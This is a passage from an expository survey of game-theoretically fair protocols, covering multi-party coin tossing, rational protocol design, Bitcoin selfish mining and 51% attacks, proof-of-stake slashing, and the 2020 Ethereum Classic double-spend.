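Cleve's theorem still applies, since a player can bias the coin by quitting, but the bias never favours the player who quits. In the exclusive-or example, Alice is tempted to quit because she can leave with the answer. Quitting a coin toss gives her no similar advantage, because winning is worth something only if Bob accepts the result.

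*A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Wu, Asharov and Shi, 2022) extends this idea to groups. Each player has a publicly known preference for 0 or 1 and gets a payoff of 1 if the coin matches it. A protocol counts as fair if no coalition of up to $t$ players can noticeably raise its members' total expected payoff.

When each side has two players, the group can pick one representative from each to play Blum's game. If two players with the same preference collude, their representative still has no reason to quit. If two players with opposite preferences collude, they gain nothing from either result. Three colluders can break the protocol if they include both representatives, who can then produce whichever result two of the three prefer.

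Chung and colleagues had shown in 2018 that no protocol withstands a coalition of everyone but one player unless all players but one prefer the same result. Wu and colleagues found that the outlook is much better for somewhat smaller coalitions, and worked out the exact limit. If $n_1$ players prefer 1 and $n_0$ prefer 0, with $n_1\ge n_0\ge1$ and at least three players in all, the largest coalition that a protocol can withstand has size

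$$t=\begin{cases}n_1-\lfloor n_0/2\rfloor & \text{if } n_1\ge\tfrac52 n_0,\\[2pt] n_1+1 & \text{if } n_1=n_0 \text{ is odd},\\[2pt] \left\lfloor\tfrac23 n_1-\tfrac16 n_0\right\rfloor+\lceil n_0/2\rceil & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For ten players this gives:

| How the players divide | Largest coalition the protocol can withstand |
|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 9 |
| 8 and 2 | 7 |
| 7 and 3 | 6 |
| 6 and 4 | 5 |
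| 5 and 5 | 6 |

The limit rises again for an even split because a coalition with three members from each side doesn't care about the result, so the definition allows it to fix the coin.

In the protocol for eight parties against two, for example, each side first produces its own coin. Every member picks a random bit and splits it among the members of their side with Shamir's secret sharing, and the side's coin is the exclusive-or of these bits. Reconstructing a bit takes two shares on the smaller side and seven on the larger. The smaller side reveals its coin first, then the larger side reveals its own. The result is the exclusive-or of the two coins. If the smaller side fails to reveal its coin, that coin counts as 0. If the larger side fails, the final result is 0, which its members don't want.

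A coalition with seven members on the larger side can read the others' bits before choosing its own, and so set that side's coin to 1. To force a final result of 1, it must also stop the smaller side from revealing its coin, which takes one of that side's two members, so the attack needs eight players. Only two players are needed to stop the larger side from revealing its coin, but a coalition that includes two of them can never prefer 0, since only two players overall do.

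This version assumes that colluders only quit or choose their random bits late. The full protocol uses a secure computation that identifies anyone who disrupts it, so the others can expel that player and try again. The limits are exact because no protocol can withstand larger coalitions, even ones whose members can only quit.

Wu and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, that no coalition can reduce an outsider's expected payoff. This is much harder to meet, because a coalition may accept a loss to hurt someone. With ten players and at least two on each side, a protocol can protect outsiders against any four colluders, but no protocol can protect them against six. Neither requirement rules out empty threats.

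### Beyond a simple coin

Several later papers relax the assumptions about the coin and the players. *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Sampling* (Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni, 2024) gives protocols for biased coins and for choices among more than two results. Tossing a two-sided coin several times doesn't always work for these, because tosses that are each game-theoretically fair can together produce a choice that isn't. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers players who each value every possible result differently. One of its protocols withstands coalitions with a majority of the players, and another withstands coalitions whose members hold a majority of the total utility at stake. *Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences* (Branco, Soni and colleagues, 2025) is for players who don't want to disclose which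 result they prefer.

All of this depends on cryptography. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) proved in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help* that if colluders have unlimited computing power, assuming that the players are rational barely helps. In that case, if half or more of the players may collude, no protocol is fair even in the game-theoretic sense, except in a group of four where three prefer the same result. Without a broadcast channel, the threshold drops to a third of the players even if the colluders' computing power is limited, again with one small exception.

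*Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) also gets around Cleve's theorem for coin tossing, without assuming anything about what the players want. It uses delay functions, which take a certain amount of time to compute however many computers work on them. Cleve's cheater has to know how the coin will land before deciding whether to quit, and a delay function can hide that information until it is too late to use it. The coin stays fair even if all players but one are malicious, including players willing to lose the toss to spoil it for someone else.

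## Protocol design as a game against an attacker

In the protocols described so far, each party decides whether following the program serves its own interests. The branches of a bank have no conflicting interests and will run whatever program head office sends them. The threat is an outsider who might take over some of their computers. Garay, Katz and colleagues, in *Rational Protocol Design* (2013), treat this situation as a game between a designer, who publishes a protocol, and an attacker, who studies it and picks the attack that benefits it most. The honest parties make no choices. The model also covers selfish parties who work together, if the analyst treats their coalition as the attacker.

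### Traitors with known preferences

A year earlier, Groce, Katz and colleagues applied a similar idea in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (2012) to a classic problem in which a group of generals must agree on whether to attack a city or retreat, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all reach the same decision, and if they all start with the same opinion, that must be their decision.

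In the standard model, this is impossible once half the generals may be traitors, even with a broadcast channel. Suppose four generals are split two against two in their opinions. Each pair must stick to its own opinion, because the other two could be traitors who are following the protocol perfectly. If all four are loyal, they therefore fail to agree.

Now suppose the designer knows that the traitors most want the loyal generals to disagree, and otherwise prefer a retreat to an attack. All the generals broadcast their votes. If the votes are unanimous, the generals do what they voted for, and otherwise they attack. When the loyal generals all want to retreat, a traitor who votes to attack causes an attack, the outcome the traitors like least, so the traitors vote to retreat too. In every other case the loyal generals attack, which the rules allow. This protocol works for any number of traitors.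 Groce and colleagues prove that whenever the designer knows the traitors' order of preferences, there is a protocol that works for any number of traitors, even without a broadcast channel.

The protocol fails if the designer is wrong about the traitors' preferences. If the traitors actually prefer an attack, a single vote from one of them sends the loyal generals into battle even when they all wanted to retreat. If the designer knows only that the traitors like disagreement best, agreement is impossible once a third of the generals may be traitors. Agreement is possible with any number of traitors below half if the designer knows only that they like disagreement least. Under that assumption, a general can also announce an order by sending it to everyone, however many traitors there are, because a treacherous sender does not want to send conflicting orders.

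Groce and colleagues also found that their protocols are not always safe to combine. The generals normally reach agreement by broadcasting their opinions one after another and following the majority. But an attacker may accept a result it dislikes in one broadcast because that result helps it in the final vote.

### Putting a price on each breach

Garay and colleagues extend the approach to protocols for computing any function. They start from the usual comparison with an ideal world but weaken its trusted party by letting it accept two improper commands. One replaces the honest parties' output with a false one. The other reveals what the output would be for some choice of the corrupted parties' inputs, without committing them to those inputs.

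For every attack on the real protocol, a simulator has to produce indistinguishable results in this ideal world, and it may use the improper commands to do so. Let $R$ be the attacker's payoff for a false result, $P$ the payoff for a breach of privacy, and $c$ the cost of corrupting one party. The attacker's expected payoff is

$$R\cdot\Pr[\text{false result}] + P\cdot\Pr[\text{privacy breach}] - c\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of corrupted parties}].$$

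A simulator could also issue improper commands for no reason, so the analyst uses the simulator that gives the attacker the lowest payoff. The attacker therefore gets credit only for breaches that the attack makes unavoidable. The analyst assumes the inputs and other circumstances that suit the attacker best. If no simulator can reproduce an attack even with the improper commands, the analyst treats its payoff as infinite.

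A protocol is attack-payoff secure if no attack on it earns noticeably more than the attacker could earn against a trusted party that accepts no improper commands. Against that trusted party, corrupting anyone only lowers the attacker's payoff, so security means that no attack makes a profit. A protocol is attack-payoff optimal if no other protocol leaves the attacker with a noticeably lower maximum payoff. Optimality lets a designer compare protocols when none is secure.

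Garay and colleagues prove that a protocol is optimal exactly when the designer's choice of it and the attacker's best responses form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, up to negligible gains. Subgame perfection is unproblematic here because the game has only two moves. The protocol and the attack must be efficient programs, but the designer and the attacker have unlimited time to choose them.

### When break-ins become cheaper

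Suppose Alice and Bob want to compute a function, and both kinds of breach are worth 10 to the attacker. One protocol always produces a correct output, but an attacker who controls Alice or Bob can breach the other's privacy and earn $10-c$.

A second protocol begins with a secure computation that splits the answer into two parts, gives one to each player, and chooses at random who will learn the answer first. The chosen player then receives the other's part before sending their own. If one player quits, the other replaces the quitter's input with a default value and computes the function alone.

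An attacker who controls Alice gains only if she goes first, which happens half the time. She can then learn the answer for her real input and quit, leaving Bob with an answer for the default input. A simulator can treat this as either kind of breach, so the attacker's payoff counts only the less valuable one. The attacker therefore earns at most $\min(P,R)/2-c$, or $5-c$ here.

| Cost of corrupting a party | Profit from attacking the first protocol | Profit from attacking the second protocol |
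|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | −7 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |

If corruption costs 12, the first protocol is good enough, because the attacker does best by not attacking. If the cost falls to 4, the designer should switch to the second protocol, which still leaves the attacker a profit. But Garay and colleagues prove that for some functions no protocol does better.

In this example, the attacker must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. If the attacker could wait until the order was known and then corrupt whoever goes first, it could again earn up to 6.

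### Larger groups

With more parties, the attacker may have to pay to corrupt several of them. Suppose there are ten parties and each costs 3 to corrupt. Garay and colleagues' protocol is fully secure if most parties are honest and gives correct outputs even if they are not. To breach privacy, the attacker must corrupt at least five parties, which costs 15, so no attack is profitable if a privacy breach is worth less than 15 to the attacker.

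If both kinds of breach are valuable enough, some functions have no attack-payoff secure protocol. For $n$ parties, this happens when

$$P > tc \quad\text{and}\quad R > (n-t)c$$

for some $t$ of at least $n/2$. With ten parties and $t=7$, the limits are 21 for privacy and 9 for false results. A secure protocol does exist if $P+R<tc$ and $R<(n-t)c$, even when the attacker chooses its victims as the protocol goes along. In the example, the two payoffs must add up to less than 21, and a false result must be worth less than 9.

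The impossibility result doesn't apply to some functions, whatever the payoffs are. For these functions, the designer can make the probability that a protocol's results differ from the ideal smaller than one over any chosen polynomial. If a breach is worth a million and corrupting a party costs 4, the designer aims for a probability below four in a million. The attacker can still cheat occasionally, as Cleve's theorem implies for coin tosses, but the expected gain is less than the cost of corrupting a party.

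Garay and colleagues also prove a composition theorem, which addresses the problem Groce and colleagues ran into. A designer can analyze a protocol that uses an ideal broadcast channel and then replace the channel with any protocol that is secure in the standard sense. The replacement does not noticeably raise the attacker's maximum payoff. If the substitute is only attack-payoff secure, the theorem only limits how much the designer can lose. Garay and colleagues argue, using backward induction much as Kol and Naor did, that earlier rational protocols did not allow even the first kind of replacement.

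### Ranking unfair protocols

The two-party protocol is fairer when the order is random than when Alice always learns the answer first, but the standard definition classifies both versions as unfair. *How Fair is Your Protocol?* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2015) compares them by the attacker's payoff. If being the only one to learn the answer is worth 10 and corrupting Alice does not reduce the payoff, an attacker who controls her gets 10 when she always goes first and an average of 5 when the order is random.

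These comparisons give a partial order of protocols, and the 2015 paper identifies the fairest ones for secure computation with two or more parties. The only earlier notion that allowed such comparisons was the one based on a small chance of departing from the ideal. The new notion is strictly stronger for a special class of payoffs. Comparing the two notions also exposed a flaw in the older definition, which the paper repairs.

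### Bitcoin without an honest majority

Bitcoin miners add blocks of transactions to a shared chain by trying random numbers until one solves a puzzle. They are supposed to publish each new block at once and always extend the longest chain. Miners with most of the computing power can build a rival chain in secret and release it once it is longer, which undoes transactions that others thought were final. Cryptographers call the resulting split a fork, and their proofs of Bitcoin's security rule it out by assuming that honest miners hold most of the computing power. Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, asked why large mining pools had not combined to attack Bitcoin in this way, and why honest miners kept mining even though the pools could do so.

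In the basic version of their model, the attacker earns

$$b\cdot\mathbb{E}[B]-m\cdot\mathbb{E}[Q],$$

where $b$ is the block reward in dollars, $B$ the number of the attacker's blocks that end up in the chain, $m$ the cost of one attempt at the puzzle, and $Q$ the number of attempts. The designer's payoff is the honest miners' income minus their costs, with an enormous penalty for a fork. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, as it was in the original framework.

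With these payoffs, no coalition gains by deviating, however much computing power it has. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, each attempt earns at most $pb-m$ on average, and a coalition can already earn that by mining openly. At most, it will use any control it has over the network to deliver its own blocks first. Selfish mining, in which a miner withholds blocks to win a larger share of the rewards, does not help, because the payoff depends on the number of blocks a miner wins rather than its share of them, and the puzzle's difficulty is fixed.

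Honest miners also need a reason to continue. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and one in 100,000 succeeds, a block costs \$100 on average, so they should stop if the reward is worth less than that. Badertscher and colleagues prove that a sufficiently high reward keeps them mining, but their conditions leave open what happens when the reward is between these two levels.

Transaction fees can make deviation profitable. The results still hold if every miner always has enough transactions to fill a block up to the maximum permitted reward. But if only one waiting transaction pays a fee, and only the attacker has received it, the attacker will keep it secret. An attacker with a majority could also fork the chain to make sure its own block contains the transaction. Badertscher and colleagues suggest fixing the total reward per block, so that miners have less reason to compete for particular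 transactions.

### The missing payoff

The 2018 analysis keeps miners separate from users, so it leaves out the main reason for forking a chain. An attacker can sell some coins, fork the chain to undo the transfer, and keep both the coins and the money. *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, by Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, later added a payoff for this, but in its model there was still no reason to attack as long as mining was profitable.

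This is because the attacker in the model can mine for as long as it likes. Suppose a fork is worth \$1 million and honest mining earns \$10,000 a day. Another hundred days of honest mining earns as much as the fork, so for any attack there is an honest strategy that earns at least as much. Real attackers do not reason this way. Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency, suffered three majority attacks in August 2020.

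In the corrected model, the value of block rewards can fall until mining is no longer profitable. An attack is then the best choice if the payoff from forking is large enough. In the paper's calculations using figures for Ethereum Classic, an attacker who plans to stay for only a week can profit by renting equipment but not by buying it.

The paper also shows how to deter such attacks by making users wait for more blocks before they treat a transaction as final. Once mining stops being profitable in the long run, a rational attacker will spend only a limited amount on an attack, and can therefore undo only a limited number of blocks. The designer makes users wait for more blocks than that. This protects against any strategy by a profit-seeking attacker, but the wait must be longer when the fork is more valuable.

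### Attackers who want their data accepted

An attacker may also need the system to keep working. Programs that run on a blockchain have little computing power, so they may pay outside computers to do heavy work such as training a machine-learning model. Proving that the work is correct can take more computation than doing it. Another approach accepts results unless someone disputes them, but it can take days to settle and treats harmless rounding differences as fraud. The program could instead give the same task to several computers and compare the answers, which normally requires an honest majority.

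*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) reviews a way to do without that majority when computers are paid only for answers that the program, called the decoder, accepts. An honest computer reports the true value plus an error of at most $\Delta$. The decoder accepts the reports if the highest and lowest differ by at most $\eta\Delta$, and uses their midpoint as its estimate. The decoder announces $\eta$ first, and the attacker then chooses what to report.

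Suppose the true value is 50, $\Delta$ is 1, the honest report is 50.4 and the attacker reports 54. Two honest reports never differ by more than 2, so a strict decoder with $\eta=2$ rejects this pair, which differs by 3.6. A decoder with $\eta=6.75$ accepts the pair and estimates 52.2.

Tolerating false reports can be worthwhile because the attacker also loses when the decoder rejects them. In one of the review's examples, the decoder's payoff is 25 times the probability of acceptance minus the mean squared error. The attacker values both acceptance and error. Its best response gives these results:

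| Threshold | Probability of acceptance | Mean squared error | Decoder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta=2$ | 0.37 | 2.10 | 7.15 |
| $\eta=6.75$ (the decoder's best choice) | 0.807 | 10.07 | 10.1 |

The looser threshold more than doubles the chance of getting an answer. But a mean squared error of 10.07 corresponds to a typical error of about 3.2, more than three times the largest error an honest computer can make. The decoder benefits from the looser threshold only because it values having an answer so highly. In another example, where the decoder cares more about accuracy and the attacker less about acceptance, the decoder chooses $\eta=2$ and the attacker makes sure that the decoder never accepts anything.

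Running more computers doesn't help the attacker, even if only one computer is honest, because only the highest and lowest reports count. If the attacker supplies both, say 46 and 54, the honest report lies between them and the midpoint tends to be closer to the truth. However, having more honest computers than expected can leave the decoder worse off if it set its threshold for the worst case, because the attacker adjusts its reports. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the framework to results with many components, such as the gradients used to train a model.

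### Where the prices come from

All these results depend on an estimate of what an attack is worth, and that estimate can be badly wrong, as it was in the 2018 analysis of Bitcoin.

Badertscher and colleagues point out that if a protocol is attack-payoff secure for every payoff function, it is also secure against malicious parties in the usual sense. Achieving results that are impossible in the standard model therefore requires some restriction on the attacker's payoff function.

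Such a restriction can be loose. Garay and colleagues note that nearly all their results need only bounds on the payoffs. They make an exception for the protocols with a small chance of departing from the ideal, but even for these, an upper bound on the value of a breach and a lower bound on the cost of corruption seem to be enough to choose that chance. A bank may be able to estimate both, though bounds on the listed breaches don't cover any that were left off the list.

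Badertscher and colleagues propose using the payoffs as a fallback. If most miners are honest, Bitcoin is secure whatever the others want, and the economic argument matters only if that assumption fails. This limits the damage from a wrong estimate of the payoffs, but it doesn't protect users if a majority attacks, because security then depends on that estimate.

A decoder may also be able to learn how the attacker behaves. In *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025), the decoder doesn't know the attacker's utility function, so it tries many thresholds and records how often it accepts the reports at each one. It can't measure its error directly because it doesn't know the true value. But if the attacker prefers both more acceptance and more error, the acceptance rate at each threshold determines the error that an optimal attacker causes, whatever the attacker's exact utility function.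 The decoder can therefore calculate its own payoff for each threshold and choose the best one.

The method assumes that the attacker responds to each threshold without thinking ahead. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave open whether a more patient attacker could behave misleadingly at first to steer the decoder towards a bad threshold. Learning also takes many rounds in which mistakes must be tolerable, so the method suits routine computations better than a payment system, where an attacker needs only one successful theft.

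## Whether honest mining is an equilibrium

The 2018 analysis of Bitcoin found that no coalition of miners gains by deviating, but it assumed that a miner's utility depends only on the number of blocks won and that the puzzle's difficulty is fixed. Other utility functions lead to different answers.

In a proof-of-work system such as Bitcoin, the players are the miners. A miner's chance of finding the next block is proportional to its computing power, and a block earns its reward only if it ends up in the longest chain. Miners deviate if they extend a different chain or delay publishing blocks they have found. In a proof-of-stake system such as Ethereum, the players are the validators, who put up deposits (their stake) and earn rewards for proposing blocks and voting on them. Their most serious deviation is to vote for two conflicting blocks.

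*Slow and Steady* (Avarikioti, Karakostas and colleagues, 2026) lists the utilities that researchers give these players: absolute rewards, absolute profit, the player's share of all rewards, that share minus costs, payoffs with deposits and penalties, and payoffs with outside income such as bribes. Honest mining can be an equilibrium for miners too small to affect the chain alone, but large miners have more options. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) credits Biais and colleagues with the most general proof of the result for small miners, which also allows other equilibria.

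### Selfish mining

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a pool of miners with less than half of the computing power can win more than its share of the rewards by keeping new blocks secret. Suppose everyone outside the pool follows the protocol. Let $\alpha$ be the pool's share of all computing power, and let $\gamma$ be the share of the honest miners' power that builds on the pool's block when two branches are equally long.

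Each cycle starts with a single public chain and can go three ways:

1. **Honest miners find the next block.** They earn one block, and a new cycle begins.
2. **The pool finds a block and hides it, but honest miners find the one after.** The pool publishes immediately, so two branches tie. If the pool finds the next block, it earns two. If an honest miner finds it on top of the pool's block, each side earns one. If an honest miner finds it on top of the honest block, the honest miners earn two.
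3. **The pool finds two blocks in a row.** It keeps mining on its own branch until its lead falls to one, then publishes everything. The honest miners' blocks since the split become worthless.

In the third case, each new block shortens the pool's lead by $1-2\alpha$ on average, so the lead falls from two to one after an average of $1/(1-2\alpha)$ blocks. The pool finds a fraction $\alpha$ of these, in addition to its first two. Averaged over all three cases, the pool earns

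$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\bigl[2\alpha+\gamma(1-\alpha)\bigr]+\alpha^2\Bigl[2+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\Bigr]$$

blocks per cycle, and the honest miners earn

$$(1-\alpha)+\alpha(1-\alpha)^2(2-\gamma).$$

The pool beats honest mining if its share of the total exceeds $\alpha$. For pools below one half, this condition simplifies to $\gamma(1-2\alpha)>1-3\alpha$, or

$$\alpha>\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}.$$

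| $\gamma$ | Smallest profitable pool | Share of blocks won by a pool with 30% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 27.3% |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 32.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 38.1% |

The pool takes a risk only when it has exactly one secret block. If $\gamma$ is 1, all honest miners build on the pool's block in a tie, so the risk disappears. Eyal and Sirer thought that a pool could get $\gamma$ close to 1, because miners build on whichever block they hear of first. The pool could scatter listening computers through the network to spread its block faster.

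They also predicted that rational miners would keep joining a profitable selfish pool until it had a majority, since each member earns more as the pool grows. They acknowledged that some miners might refuse out of loyalty to the system. Their formula assumes a single selfish pool, so it doesn't show what happens when several pools hide blocks from each other.

### A larger share of fewer blocks

Selfish mining wastes some of the pool's work as well as other people's. Take the 30% pool with $\gamma=1/2$, over the time in which honest mining would add 100 blocks to the chain:

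| | Honest mining | Selfish mining at the old difficulty | Selfish mining after the difficulty adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool's blocks | 30 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| Other miners' blocks | 70 | 53.1 | 67.3 |

At the old difficulty, the pool gets a larger share of the blocks but fewer blocks. A miner who cares about the number of blocks rather than the share should therefore stay honest, which agrees with the 2018 analysis. But Bitcoin resets the difficulty roughly every two weeks to keep blocks ten minutes apart on average. Once the puzzle becomes easier, the pool also earns more blocks. By these figures, the first adjustment comes after about 18 days, and the pool needs about four more weeks to recover what it lost. A lasting fall of just over 8% in the coin's price would cancel the later gain.

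A designer could remove the gain in absolute rewards by having miners report abandoned blocks and counting these when setting the difficulty. The difficulty would then stay the same, and the pool would get only 25.8 blocks. This would not stop a pool that cares about its share of the rewards, for instance because it wants to drive competitors out.

Eyal and Sirer proposed a different fix, in which miners choose at random between tied branches. This sets $\gamma$ to 1/2 and raises the threshold for their strategy to 1/4. But Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, found that attackers with less than a quarter of the mining power could still gain under this rule, which limits strong attackers but helps medium-sized ones.

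Sapirshtein and colleagues treat mining as a series of decisions. After every new block, the attacker can accept the honest chain, publish a longer branch, publish an equally long one, or wait. Their algorithm can find a strategy as close to optimal as desired. This strategy improves on Eyal and Sirer's mainly by choosing better when to give up an attack, and the improvement is usually small. A review, *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024), gives the resulting profit threshold as 23.21%, slightly below the 25% that Eyal and Sirer's strategy requires when $\gamma$ is 1/2. An attacker who wins every tie does best by using each of its blocks to displace an honest one, which yields a share of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or 42.9% for the 30% pool.

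Sapirshtein and colleagues proved that if blocks take time to spread through the network, a miner of any size has some strategy that beats honest mining. Honest mining is therefore not an exact equilibrium in that model, though it could still be an approximate one if small miners gain only a negligible amount by deviating.

### What it costs to deter theft

Selfish miners take rewards from other miners, but an attacker with a majority of the computing power can also steal from users by reversing payments. Budish calculates how much miners must earn to make such an attack unprofitable.

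Suppose honest miners run $N$ units of computing power, each costing $c$ for the time between two blocks. Miners join until they only break even, so $Nc=p$, where $p$ is the reward per block. An outsider who attacks with $A$ times the honest miners' power for the time of $t$ blocks spends $ANct$. If a successful attack is worth $V$, the attacker stays away only if $ANct>V$. Substituting $p$ for $Nc$ gives

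$$p>\frac{V}{At}.$$

In Budish's main example, the attacker makes fraudulent payments for an hour and recipients wait another hour before handing over the goods. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest power for 14 blocks, so it costs about 20 block rewards. To deter it, miners must therefore earn 5% of what an attack could steal on each block. Deterring a theft of \$1 billion would take \$50 million per block, or \$2.6 trillion a year. Bitcoin miners have earned about \$250,000 per block in recent years, which by this formula deters thefts of up to \$5 million.

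Users can reduce this cost by waiting longer. If the payments and the waiting period together last a week, the annual cost of deterring a \$1 billion theft falls to about \$48 billion. But doubling the amount that could be stolen still doubles the rewards that must be paid continuously. Police and courts are cheaper because they can deter many thefts at once without guarding every bank. The formula leaves out the block rewards the attacker collects, which in ideal conditions would cover the entire cost of the attack.

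The calculation assumes that the attacker's equipment keeps its value. Bitcoin's specialized chips are useless for most other purposes, so an attack that destroyed the currency would also destroy the attacker's investment. Budish estimates the equipment needed to match the honest miners at \$12.5 billion, about 2,500 times the \$5 million above. This could explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin this way. But it protects users only if an attack would make the currency collapse, which would ruin them too. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, add that there is only weak evidence that such thefts make a currency's price collapse.

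### Destroying the attacker's deposit

Proof-of-stake systems can punish attackers without ruining everyone else. In Ethereum, a block needs signatures from two thirds of the stake to become final, so two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake sign both. Their signatures prove their guilt, and the protocol can destroy their deposits, which is called slashing. An attack then costs the value of the deposits rather than the much smaller cost of locking them up for a few hours.

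Budish and colleagues asked when a protocol can guarantee that anyone who creates conflicting histories pays for it while honest participants lose nothing:

| Conditions | Can the protocol guarantee targeted punishment? |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest participants may go offline | Not if the attacker controls half of the resources |
| Honest stakeholders stay online, but message delays have no known limit | Not if the attacker controls a third |
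| Honest stakeholders stay online and delays have a known limit | Yes, if the attacker controls less than two thirds |

To see why the first guarantee fails, suppose two equally large groups each extend their own chain. The honest group hears nothing from the other, which only pretends to have heard nothing and later publishes its conflicting chain. Someone who arrives afterwards can't tell which group lied, so any rule that punishes the liars would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed. This argument applies to Bitcoin and all the usual longest-chain systems, including those based on stake.

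In the second case, three groups each hold a third of the stake. The network cuts the two honest groups off from each other, while the malicious group communicates with both and helps each one confirm a different history. By the time the honest groups reconnect and discover the conflict, the malicious group has sold its stake.

The protocol that achieves the third result uses three stages of voting so that evidence of guilt reaches everyone before the guilty can withdraw their deposits. It resembles Ethereum, which also makes validators wait to withdraw and penalizes those who go offline. But the two protocols differ, so the theorem supports Ethereum's general design without proving that Ethereum has this guarantee.

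The result also covers only conflicting histories. Validators with more than a third of the stake can stop Ethereum from finalizing blocks by going silent, and nobody can prove that they did it on purpose. Budish calculates that, under the rules in force in 2024, this would cost 0.09% of the honest validators' total stake for a day and 4.68% for a week.

### Finding accomplices without risk

A validator rarely has enough stake to attack alone, so it needs accomplices. Slashing should make looking for them dangerous, because a validator who signs two conflicting blocks to see who joins in creates evidence against itself. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows how rational validators can avoid this danger.

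In their scheme, validators first use a public program on the blockchain to register their willingness to attack. The usual rule punishes only double signing, so registering is not an offence. After a deadline, the program adds up the registered stake. The validators attack only if there is enough to finalize conflicting blocks and keep transactions out of the chain. They then exclude every transaction that would slash them until they have withdrawn their deposits.

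Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that following this plan is a Nash equilibrium for any positive gain from the attack, however large the deposits. Validators don't need to know in advance how many others will join. Paying informers does not stop the attack if each participant posts collateral that covers what it could earn by betraying the rest. A rule against registering also fails, because validators can register anonymously.

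Everyone staying honest is also an equilibrium in the basic game, since one small validator gains nothing by registering alone. But if the others either stay honest or follow the plan, registering is never worse than staying honest and sometimes better. The one-round broadcast in secret sharing has the same weakness.

This is consistent with the result of Budish and colleagues, whose guarantee covers only coalitions with up to two thirds of the stake. It shows that a larger coalition could form without anyone risking a deposit. Some other models exclude such coalitions by assumption. For example, *Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* (2026) studies how much stake validators commit for a share of a common reward pool, but considers only deviations by a single validator.

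The scheme is idealized, and Chung and Liu-Zhang leave out the chance that an attack would reduce the value of the attackers' own coins. That loss could easily outweigh a small gain. Users could also agree outside the protocol to abandon the attackers' chain and confiscate their coins on a new one, and the attackers could not use their votes to prevent this.

### Income from outside the system

A validator who never signs conflicting blocks may still have reasons to deviate that the protocol does not control. Whoever assembles a block can see a user's pending trade and place their own trades immediately before and after it, profiting at the user's expense. Avarikioti and colleagues propose requiring everyone to spend time computing a delay function before a transaction becomes valid. If the delay is long enough, the user's trade is final before anyone can finish preparing a transaction that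 exploits it. They prove that this can preserve an equilibrium that would hold without such opportunities. They also describe another equilibrium in which all participants deviate to try to exploit such an opportunity.

Ford and Böhme (2019) argue in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* that outside income defeats any open system whose security depends on rational participants. Suppose an attack on a currency would lose money within the system. Alice places a large bet in another market that the currency's price will fall, and then attacks. Her bet earns more than the attack loses. She is rational but looks malicious to the system's designer, so Ford and Böhme conclude that the designer should have planned for malicious participants from the start.

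Their argument has three premises. One is that anybody can join anonymously, so nobody can punish Alice afterwards. This is plausible for mining, but she may be easier to trace through her bets, and Budish notes that such an attacker might face fines or prison. But a system that relies on these penalties depends on the law for its security. Ford and Böhme accept that their argument doesn't apply to closed groups with known members, and may not apply to a national currency with verified identities.

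They also assume that someone outside can raise funds comparable to the system's total value. Alice also needs other people to take the opposite side of her bets. By Budish's figures, open Bitcoin futures on the major crypto exchanges were worth about \$24 billion in April 2024. If the currency became worthless, Alice would need slightly more than half of those contracts to make up for \$12.5 billion of ruined equipment, and she would have to acquire them without alerting anyone. Open Ethereum futures were worth about \$9.5 billion. According to Chung and Liu-Zhang, validators have roughly \$100 billion at stake, so \$9.5 billion of bets could not make up for losing a third of that stake. But Ford and Böhme expect these markets to grow with the currencies, and a coalition that can block its own slashing would have smaller losses to make up for.

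The remaining premise is that the system depends on its assumption about behaviour, so that violating it makes a visible failure more likely. This is true of any protocol that is secure only among rational parties, and equally of one that needs an honest majority, because Alice can buy enough computing power or stake to break that assumption too. Ford and Böhme state the argument for every kind of behavioural assumption. Planning for malicious participants therefore protects the system only up to the threshold in its security proof. Beyond that threshold, Alice will attack if her bets can win more than the attack costs, so the designer still has to estimate both amounts.

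## What deployed blockchains show about rational behaviour

Live blockchains leave a public record of the blocks the network kept. Records of discarded blocks exist only if someone was monitoring at the time. Researchers can use these records to compare what miners and validators did with what would have paid them best. Their motives and their earnings elsewhere are much harder to find out.

### Renting a majority

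A rational attacker who can rent most of a currency's computing power should use it to spend coins twice whenever the coins are worth more than the rent. *Majority is Not Required* (2023) reports that attackers used rented power to spend coins twice on Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic in 2020.

Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs the first of the 2020 attacks on Ethereum Classic (ETC) by comparing the discarded chain with the one that replaced it.

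1. From 29 to 31 July, the attacker withdrew about 807,000 ETC from an exchange, apparently OKEx.
2. At 16:36 UTC on 31 July, the attacker began mining a secret branch with power rented at double the usual price. In this branch, the coins moved to the attacker's own wallets.
3. On the public chain, the attacker sent the same coins back to the exchange, which had no reason to doubt the deposits.
4. At 04:53 the next morning, the attacker published the secret branch. It was longer, so the network adopted it and the deposits disappeared.

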